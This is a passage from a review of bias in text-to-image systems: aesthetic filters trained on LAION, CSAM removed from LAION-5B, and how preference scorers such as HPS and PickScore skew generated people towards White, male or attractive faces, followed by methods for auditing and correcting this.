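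No work from the African, Islamic or Egyptian departments scored 6.5 or higher. At the museum's average rate, about nine Islamic works, nine Egyptian works and four works from the department that includes Africa would have done so, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", in which the predictor scores all art by Western taste.

Much of the difference may instead come from the kind of object. European sculpture and decorative art did almost as badly, with one image out of 37,709, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of all, although both are central to the Western tradition. Nearly all of the 177 top images are flat pictures, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Taylor and colleagues accept that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may be part of the reason. Comparing paintings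 from Islamic manuscripts with European paintings of similar subjects would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a strict cut-off removes masks, vessels and carvings from a generator's training data, and with them most of the art of some cultures.

The evidence for a preference for realism is stronger, because it comes from comparing paintings with each other. In WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly Western and modern works, 12% of cityscapes scored at least 6.5, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Édouard Cortès, who painted street scenes of Paris, had 208 of 214 works above the cut-off. Picasso had one of 762, and Dalí and Warhol had none.

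Taylor and colleagues also find a "male gaze" in the predictor, based mainly on how often high-scoring captions mention women. The art scores don't clearly support this. Only three of 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5, and the median for nudes was 5.45, well below the 5.90 for portraits. The caption results could come from a preference for portrait photography, in which women may appear more often. Sorting the web images by subject before comparing captions would test this.

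### Where the ratings came from

Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's three sets of training ratings through papers, code and a video by LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann:

| Source | Images | Average ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography contest site | 255,530 | 210 | Members of the site, 2002–2012 |
| AI-generated images | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
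| Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

About 60% of the images are photographs from an English-language contest site, which could explain why realistic landscapes and portraits score well. For the AI-generated images, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of the ratings. The documentation for these images warns that the volunteers were mostly from Western countries and that their taste leans towards fantasy and science.

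The ratings also measure different things. Contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme, and photographs on themes such as fear got lower scores. The volunteers rated each image by itself. LAION averaged the contest ratings, which hides disagreement. The photographs that divided voters most were often unconventional. Schuhmann gave the three sources equal weight because he liked the results best that way. In the video he encouraged others to improve on the predictor, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

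### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mostly compared digital fingerprints of the images with lists held by child-protection organisations, so they didn't have to view the images.

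LAION withdrew the dataset at once. The following August, it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version without the 2,236 links that matched such lists (LAION, 2024). Many of these links probably no longer worked, so 2,236 is an upper limit on the number of working links to known material. About 5.5 billion pairs remain. In the stricter of the two versions of Re-LAION-5B, LAION also removed every image with an unsafe score above 0.45, about 3% of the original dataset.

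Nearly all the matching images had unsafe scores above 0.95, so the NSFW detector had flagged them. But LAION's separate filter for illegal content had missed them, and LAION had tagged other unsafe images without removing them. A strict cut-off on the unsafe score would have removed most of the matches. LAION concludes that such filters aren't reliable enough alone, and recommends that anyone collecting images from the web also check them against the lists. The lists cover only images that child-protection organisations already know about, so finding the rest still requires a classifier.

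### What developers disclose about current models

Some developers still publish their cut-offs. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a generator whose training images must have an aesthetic score of at least 4.5 in the first stage, 5.5 and 6.0 in the next two, and 6.5 for the final fine-tuning. Their unsafe score can't exceed 0.1 at any stage. The generator therefore trains on a broad range of images before the selection narrows to attractive ones. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raises its aesthetic cut-off from 3.0 to 4.6 and adds a judge built on a generative model in later stages. These numbers aren't directly comparable with LAION's unless they come from the same predictor.

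Contrastive models are still commonly used to select training data. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) uses a multilingual CLIP with a cut-off of 0.20. *BlendFusion* (2026) offers CLIPScore and the LAION predictor as optional filters for computer-rendered training images, and NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Filter* makes the same predictor available as a standard tool. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) uses SigLIP 2 to compare each image's similarity to phrases such as "a beautiful high quality photograph" with its similarity to a set of negative phrases, without using ratings. Its scores therefore reflect what web captions call beautiful rather than the taste of contest photographers and AI enthusiasts.

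Other teams now score images with generative models. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL to score every image for aesthetics, technical quality, richness and the match with its prompt. The team discards images with missing or illegible text, then those with a match score below 60 out of 100, and keeps the top 70% of the rest by aesthetic score. Fewer than half of the images from its two curated photograph sources survive. Such a model can process long captions that CLIP would cut off, but it would take an audit like Taylor and colleagues' to show whether its aesthetic scores favor a broader range of images.

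Many developers disclose much less. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes an aesthetic model trained on comparisons by people or other models, but the aesthetic model is internal, so outsiders can't test it on museum collections. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) lists safety, aesthetic and watermark filters, and says the aesthetic filter is meant to preserve a variety of styles. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Taylor and colleagues found only that the training data include "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". LAION also complains about limited disclosure for closed models such as OpenAI's DALL-E and for many models with public weights.

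Auditing a filter requires more than its published cut-off. Hong and colleagues also needed the unfiltered pool, and Taylor and colleagues needed the scorer. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for text-to-image training, used three detectors for unsafe images and released one detector's score for every image, so users can at least apply a stricter limit.

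## How scorers' biases reach generated images

The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's age, sex or skin colour, so an image generator has to supply them. The text encoder can influence these choices because the generator works from the encoder's embedding of the prompt, which may reflect associations with the word "doctor". A scorer influences them later, by selecting among finished images or by training the generator. The generator's own training images also matter, and a scorer may already have filtered those. Developers need to know which part is responsible for a bias, because replacing a biased scorer doesn't fix a biased encoder.

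### The text encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and the Safe-CLIP experiments showed that replacing that encoder alone can change the images a generator produces. The encoder's effect on how Stable Diffusion portrays people is less clear. Doh and colleagues found in 2025 that portraits from Stable Diffusion 2 associated attractiveness with trustworthiness and intelligence, a result that Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett cite in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026). Such findings come from finished images, so they can't show whether the association came from the encoder or from the generator's training images.

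Many newer generators, including FLUX.2, process the prompt with a language model or a multimodal model instead of an encoder such as CLIP. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four of these with four generators that use such encoders. They wrote 1,024 prompts about occupations, from "a botanist" to long descriptions, and generated ten images for each. A multimodal model labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people, and a bias score measured how far the results were from equal shares of each group, ignoring any attribute the prompt specified. The generators with language models had higher bias scores at every level of prompt detail, although they also followed the prompts better.

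The comparison doesn't isolate the encoder, because the two groups also differ in size, training data and later tuning. Mannering and colleagues checked which generators were trained on human preferences. They list Qwen-Image, which had the highest bias score in Park and colleagues' study, as having had such training, and two of the four generators in the other group as having had none. Some of the difference could therefore come from scorers.

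Park and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence about the encoder. Newer generators give their language model a system prompt, a fixed instruction on how to interpret what the user typed. Without it, the embeddings of neutral prompts had weaker associations with gender, while their similarity to the original prompt hardly changed. When the researchers had the language model turn its internal representations of neutral prompts back into words, the text often contained gendered terms that weren't in the prompts. The attributes in that text matched those in the generated images 64% of the time, which is only modest agreement because two sources that both mostly produce men would often match by chance.

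### Optimising single images against a scorer

Researchers can isolate the scorer's influence by varying only the scorer and keeping the encoder and generator fixed. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bias at the End of the Score* with ReNO, which adjusts an image's starting noise to raise its score. They used three fast generators and 100 steps per image.

The researchers first tested for sexual content, using prompts for full-body photos of women and men of six ethnic groups in 35 everyday situations, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A classifier rated each image before and after optimisation, and any rating above neutral counted as sexual. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of images classed as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. With one generator, PixArt-α, the increase reached 25 points.

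Classifiers for unsafe images tend to flag harmless pictures of women more than those of men, which could exaggerate this gap. Comparing each image with its earlier version removes part of the problem, but a classifier that is more likely to flag women would still register more of the changes to their pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the visible person that was bare skin, excluding the face. With PickScore, this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. This measure doesn't depend on a definition of sexual content, so the gap is probably real.

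For race, the researchers needed starting images of varied people that came from neutral prompts such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators rarely produce a varied set from such prompts, so they searched for starting noise that gave, for example, a Black female doctor. They then optimised the noise for each scorer and checked whether the person had changed. As a baseline, they used a score that no one had trained on any data and that depends only on the amount of fine detail in the image. (The main text says it rewards detail and the appendix that it penalises it, but few images changed race in either direction.)

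The first column below averages the results for images initially classed as Asian, Black or Latino, giving each group equal weight. The last column combines the published percentages with the number of images in each group. Before optimisation, 62% of all images were classed as White.

| Scorer | Non-White images then classed as White | White images then classed as non-White | All images classed as White afterwards |
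|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89% | 1% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 3% | 90% |
| CLIP | 36% | 13% | 67% |
| PickScore | 21% | 22% | 54% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Baseline | 20% | 10% | 61% |

About a fifth of the images of non-White people changed to show White people even with the baseline, probably because the search had found unusual starting points that almost any disturbance could undo. PickScore's 21% is therefore not evidence of a bias toward White people, and the overall share of images showing White people fell. HPS (the family that includes HPSv2) and ImageReward had a much larger effect, leaving almost no images of non-White people.

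The differences between scorers may partly reflect how strongly each one changed the images. The researchers used ReNO's default weight for each scorer, and these defaults don't guarantee changes of equal size.

### When CLIP is also the judge of race

The labels "White" and "non-White" in this experiment came from CLIP itself. Abdel Magid and colleagues took portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender, and averaged the CLIP image embeddings for each of eight groups. They then gave each generated image the label of the group whose average was closest to the image's own embedding.

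Labelling the images with a CLIP-based classifier could distort the result in two ways. Optimising an image for a CLIP-based score may change its CLIP embedding more than its appearance, so that the label switches while a person would see much the same face. The search for starting noise also used a CLIP model, so some of the "Black female doctors" may have matched that description mainly by CLIP's measure. The group sizes suggest a problem of this kind. The design called for 450 images per group, but the classifier labelled 1,114 as White, 461 as Black, 147 as Asian and only 78 as Latino. Either the search often failed, or the classifier assigns some labels too rarely.

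Shared CLIP features can't explain the whole pattern, though. ImageReward, which builds on BLIP, had the second-largest effect, while PickScore, which is fine-tuned from CLIP, hardly differed from the baseline on this measure. Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the scores. With HPS, about 25% of non-White images became White when the score was lowered, compared with 89% when it was raised. This suggests that the classifier wasn't simply calling any heavily altered image White, because lowering the score should then have had much the same effect as raising it.

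Raising HPS and ImageReward scores therefore probably moves images towards what CLIP classes as White. How often people would agree with CLIP's labels is unknown. A scorer that favours bright light could make faces paler without otherwise changing them, and the researchers gave up on measuring skin tone because lighting affected it too much. The 36% for CLIP is the least reliable figure, because CLIP both scored the images and classified them. Asking people to label a few hundred of the image pairs would resolve most of this uncertainty.

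The gender results have the same weakness, but the starting images were more evenly split, with 873 classed as female and 927 as male. With ImageReward, 39% of the female images changed to male and 10% of the male images changed to female. The figures were 26% and 13% for CLIP, and 9% and 3% for the baseline.

### Scoring matched images

Optimisation shows what a scorer does to images but not why. In the second part of the study, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of existing images that show different people in otherwise similar pictures. For each prompt, they fitted the standardised score as

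score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × race × gender + error

A scorer that depended only on image quality would have β₁, β₂ and β₃ near zero. The pictures are imperfectly matched because they sometimes also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

Prompts naming an occupation produced the largest gender differences, making up an average of 27 of the top 30. Scores tended to be higher for the gender that makes up most of an occupation's American workforce. However, men also scored higher in many occupations with a female majority, while women didn't score higher in those with a male majority. Differences were smaller when the picture showed a uniform or workplace, probably because such details give the scorer something else to match with the prompt.

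HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". This looks like a general preference that depends little on the prompt. VQAScore, a multimodal judge, instead ranked images of White people above those of Black people for favourable descriptions and below them for unfavourable ones. A test with only neutral prompts could easily miss this stereotyping.

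Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, found almost the opposite order for HPS. They generated images of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, and scored them against prompts that mentioned only "a person". Images of white people ranked last with HPSv2.0 and sixth with HPSv2.1. The two studies used different images, prompts and categories, which apparently affect the racial ranking. A published ranking is therefore a poor substitute for testing a scorer on the kind of images it will score.

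### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues studied whether people rank attractive faces higher, a bias that preference data could easily contain. They showed 47 participants sets of four faces and asked them to rank the faces, half by image quality and half by aesthetic preference. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. The researchers compared only the two real ones, which should have been of similar quality. Under both instructions, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive (p = 0.002 for quality and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

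To find out whether scorers have the same bias, the researchers edited 100 photographs of faces. They changed each of 40 attributes separately, at four random strengths, which gave 16,000 images. They measured how strongly the score for the prompt "a photo of a face" followed the strength of each edit.

| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | Strongest correlate |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
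| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| CLIP | Not among the top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |
| Aesthetic predictor | Not among the top five | Blond hair (0.37) |

PickScore and HPSv2.1 were fine-tuned from CLIP models on human choices. Plain CLIP has no comparable preference for attractive faces, so the preference most likely came from those choices. HPSv3 supports this explanation because it also learned from human choices but is built on a generative model instead of CLIP. The aesthetic predictor is weaker evidence because it learned from people's ratings, mostly of photographs entered in contests, although Mannering and colleagues treat it as a control without human preference data.

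Editing one attribute can change others. "Attractive" reflects the judgement of the people who labelled the original photographs, and editing a face to look more attractive may also make it younger or smoother. PickScore's next-strongest correlates were youth and an oval face. The researchers therefore also tested HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs, and its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both. This correlation is weaker, but editing faults can't explain it. They didn't repeat the test with PickScore or HPSv2.1, which were trained only on generated images.

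Race and gender bias has a more mixed origin. Plain CLIP already ranked Black people last in most of Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests, so fine-tuned scorers may inherit some racial bias from the encoder. But compared with CLIP, HPS moved generated images much further towards depicting White people, and PickScore moved them less far. Fine-tuning on human choices can apparently strengthen or weaken the encoder's bias.

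Mannering and colleagues optimised images for HPSv2.1 with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The optimiser raised the score by making the faces attractive. With PixArt-α, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 after 20 steps, while the average attractiveness rating, given by a separate model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. In a test on 300 images with three prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age became younger.

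Those images can't confirm the shift in race, because a classifier not based on CLIP labelled every face White both before and after. When the researchers fine-tuned a different face generator on PickScore, the same classifier's labels for many faces changed from non-White to White. But that test had no baseline, and in Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiment PickScore had no more effect than the baseline. Any training might have moved the generator towards the faces it already produced most often.

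### From votes to generated videos

Cai and colleagues traced gender bias from the preference data through the scorers to generated videos. They examined pairs of images in which one showed a man and the other a woman doing the same activity. In the data behind HPSv2.0, annotators chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's data, users chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. The 11 of 18 result could easily be chance, and 18 of 26 is only suggestive.

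The scorers' biases were in the same direction as those in their data. For matched images and a prompt that said "person", HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women. The other scorers scored women higher, PickScore by 0.12 standard deviations, HPSv2.1 by 0.10, and plain CLIP by 0.07. Since plain CLIP scored women slightly higher, HPSv2.0's bias towards men must come from its fine-tuning on human choices.

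The researchers then trained a video generator on each scorer. They report gender as

(number of men − number of women) / total

which is 0 for equal numbers and 0.5 if men appear three times as often. The table converts this to the share of videos that show a man. The last column comes from 420 videos per model, with prompts that didn't mention ethnicity.

| Training reward | Videos showing a man | Videos showing a White person |
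|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | 69% | 88% |

The changes in gender match the direction of each scorer's lean but not its strength. HPSv2.0 has by far the strongest lean but raised the share of men by only 6 points. The share was already 90%, which left little room for an increase. HPSv2.1 has a lean of only 0.10 but changed the share by 29 points. That lean seems small for so large a change, and HPSv2.1's preference for attractive faces may have contributed if the generator's most attractive faces were mostly female.

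Combining a scorer with others can reverse its effect. T2V-Turbo, a video generator trained with HPSv2.1 and two other scorers, shows a man in 92% of videos, up from 88% for its base model. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a combined reward from the bias of one scorer.

Cai and colleagues' table shows that the share of White people rose slightly after training on HPSv2.1, although they conclude that the training reduced White over-representation. They measured each group's share against an equal share, and their figures add up only if the equal share is based on just the groups that appeared. Four groups appeared before training, so an equal share was 25%, but only two appeared after training on HPSv2.1, which raised it to 50%. The gap between the White share and the equal share therefore shrank from 64 to 43 points even though the White share rose. Before training, 12 of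 the 420 videos showed a Black or East Asian person, and after training on either version of HPS, none did.

Training also made the portrayals steadier. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos in which the person's apparent gender never changed between frames rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. Viewers would see this steadiness as better quality, but it would also make the bias more consistent.

### Requests for unattractive pictures

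A bias towards attractive images does more harm when the user has asked for something else. In *Position*, an opinion paper with experiments, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. They generated one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten version. They used a larger multimodal judge, whose ratings agreed well with people's, to determine which image better fitted the rewritten prompt, and checked which one scored higher for that prompt.

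| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

The right answer was usually the image made from the rewritten prompt, so a scorer that always chose the uglier image would also do well. CLIP's 91% is therefore weak evidence that it judged how well the images matched the requests. The low scores are more informative. HPSv2.1 was fine-tuned from a CLIP model but did far worse than CLIP, which again suggests that the bias comes from the human choices used in fine-tuning. HPSv3 isn't a contrastive scorer, and its 38% shows that a stronger underlying model doesn't remove this bias. A stronger model may even learn the annotators' taste more thoroughly.

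Guo and colleagues found a similar result for emotions when they edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad and scored both versions against a prompt that asked for the negative emotion. For anger prompts, HPSv2 scored the angry face higher 70% of the time, and HPSv3 did so only 19% of the time. BLIP, which hadn't been trained on preferences, did so 96% of the time.

Trained generators had the same problem. The researchers tested FLUX.1-dev before and after training with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP score, using BLIP to rate how clearly a face showed the requested emotion. After training, the rating rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for happy faces but fell from 0.51 to 0.27 for angry ones, even though one of the two scorers did well at recognising such requests.

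### Is average taste a fair default?

Developers can defend training on majority preferences by citing what users choose. Ban and colleagues, for example, trained FLUX.2 partly on such votes, and leaderboard users preferred the result to the original. Most prompts leave much of the picture open, so a generator has to fill it in, and someone who asks for "a country road" probably wants a pleasant one. Blur and odd colours are also often mistakes, so a generator that avoids them will usually be right.

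Guo and colleagues accept that general preferences can be a reasonable default, but they object when the default overrides what the user wrote. Harsh light, distortion and ugliness have a long history in art and satire, and a generator that beautifies every picture can't produce them. They also argue that people adapt to their tools. A user who keeps getting polished images may stop asking for anything else, and so end up aligned with the model. They don't measure this effect.

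The two positions are closer on explicit requests than they seem. Ban and colleagues had to supplement the preference score with checks that the images followed the prompt, and most voters also want the generator to follow instructions. Guo and colleagues cite Nano Banana, a Google image generator that produced both attractive and deliberately unattractive pictures well, as evidence that developers don't have to choose between them.

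Disagreement between users is harder to handle when a prompt leaves details open. Suppose 60% of users would choose a glossy portrait and 40% a plain one. A generator that produced both would give each group some of what it wants, but one fully optimised for the majority's choice would produce only glossy portraits. A small average preference in the votes can likewise remove a group of people from the pictures almost completely, even though no user asked for that.

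Preference data also depend on who the annotators are and which of their judgments are kept. According to Guo and colleagues, 89% of the annotators for HPSv3 were between 18 and 40. To take part, they had to agree with professional artists on 80% of test cases, and the developers kept only pairs on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. These rules remove most of the disagreement about taste along with careless answers.

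Average taste therefore seems defensible for judging qualities such as sharpness and composition when the prompt leaves them open, but it is much harder to defend for deciding who appears in a picture. The annotators compared images for quality or appeal and were not asked what a doctor should look like. Mannering and colleagues' results suggest that the annotators' choices still depended partly on the faces.

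### How to audit a scorer and its generator

An audit can trace bias from the annotators' votes to the scorer to the generated images. If the preference data are public, the auditor can select pairs that show different kinds of people for the same prompt and count how often annotators chose each kind. Counting who appears in all the preferred images doesn't show whom annotators favored, since a group can be common there just because it is common in the data.

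The auditor next generates matched images, perhaps 100 for each group, using prompts that name the group, and scores them all against a prompt that doesn't. The auditor should report differences in standard deviations of the score, because raw contrastive scores lie close together. The prompts should include occupations and both favourable and unfavourable descriptions, because some biases appear only with certain words.

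Scoring matched images can reveal a scorer's bias before anyone trains on it, but the size of the bias doesn't reliably predict its effect on the generator, so the auditor also has to compare the generator's images before and after training, using the same neutral prompts and starting noise. A run with an unrelated reward, like Abdel Magid and colleagues' baseline, shows how much change any optimisation would cause. To separate the encoder's influence from the scorer's, the auditor can repeat the test on the untrained generator with and without its system prompt, because any skew present before training can't come from the training reward.

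An auditor should include some prompts that state what the person looks like and others that ask for an unattractive face or an angry expression. The auditor can check whether the images match these prompts without deciding what a fair mix of appearances would be. For prompts about ordinary activities, the auditor should also track sexual content and bare skin separately for women and men.

The tool that labels the people in generated images shouldn't be related to the scorer. Cai and colleagues took a majority vote of three multimodal judges. The combined labels correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender but only 0.73 for ethnicity, so ethnicity needs more checking by hand. Even after checking, the labels describe how a generated person looks to someone, since an invented person has no actual gender or ethnicity.

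Results are easiest to interpret as plain counts for each group and prompt. Rare groups need large samples, because a group that appears in none of 420 videos could still have a true share as high as 0.7%. An average over all prompts can hide opposite stereotypes, such as too many male pilots and too many female nurses.

### Remedies and their results

Changing the system prompt is the easiest way to reduce bias from the encoder. Removing the system prompt reduces the bias but may make the generator worse at following users' prompts. Park and colleagues' method, FairPro, instead has the language model write a new system prompt for each request. The model first identifies stereotypes the request might trigger, then writes instructions to vary whatever the user didn't specify. For "a female data engineer", the gender stays fixed while age and ethnicity may vary.

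FairPro reduced the bias score at every level of prompt detail. Qwen-Image's GenEval score hardly changed (from 0.877 to 0.874). Generation took 5% longer with Qwen-Image and 23% longer with SANA 1.5. But FairPro acts before the image exists, so a biased scorer that later selects among the images, or optimises their starting noise, could undo its effect.

Cai and colleagues tried a reward with the opposite bias, towards women. They made 2.94 million pairs of images, one of a man and one of a woman from the same ethnic group doing the same thing, and always labelled the image of the woman as preferred. They trained a scorer on these and about 540,000 ordinary preference pairs, then used it to train the video generator. The share of videos showing a man fell from 90% to 65%. A second scorer, trained with the labels reversed, raised it to 98%.

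These findings show that the make-up of preference data can control the gender balance of generated images, but the remedy is crude. The scorer favours women whatever the activity, so unless training stops at the right point, the generator could end up showing too many women. The same bias would harm a generator that already does. Cai and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of pairs in different proportions to find the best balance, but they didn't test this.

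Mannering and colleagues correct the score itself. If S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀ A + β₁

They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. Suppose β₀ is −0.5 and β₁ is 0. A face with a score of 22.4 and an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 21.95, while a face with a score of 22.2 and an attractiveness of 0.3 drops to 22.05, so the second face now ranks higher.

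The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 others. PickScore's correlation with attractiveness was between 0.13 and 0.25 before the correction and between 0.03 and 0.11 after it. HPSv2.1's was between 0.10 and 0.29 before and between −0.01 and 0.10 after. The correlations before correction were much lower than in the editing experiment because ordinary generated images differ in many ways besides attractiveness.

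The correction takes little enough computation to use for ranking images or comparing generators. It is less certain to work as a training reward, which the researchers didn't test. Training changes the generator's images, so a correction fitted to the old ones may stop working, and the generator could learn to exploit errors in the attractiveness model. That model was correct on 81% of photographs, and its standard of attractiveness comes from the people who labelled them. If attractive faces tend to have fewer visible faults, the correction removes some information about quality.

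Collecting better votes would address the problem earlier. In Mannering and colleagues' study, asking about image quality instead of aesthetic preference reduced the influence of attractiveness (p = 0.028) but didn't eliminate it. ImageReward, whose annotators had to rate specific qualities before ranking the images, was also the preference scorer with the weakest correlation. But its annotators, images and underlying model also differ from those of the other scorers, so the instructions may not be the reason. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers could have the same people judge the same images under different instructions, then train a scorer on each set of votes.
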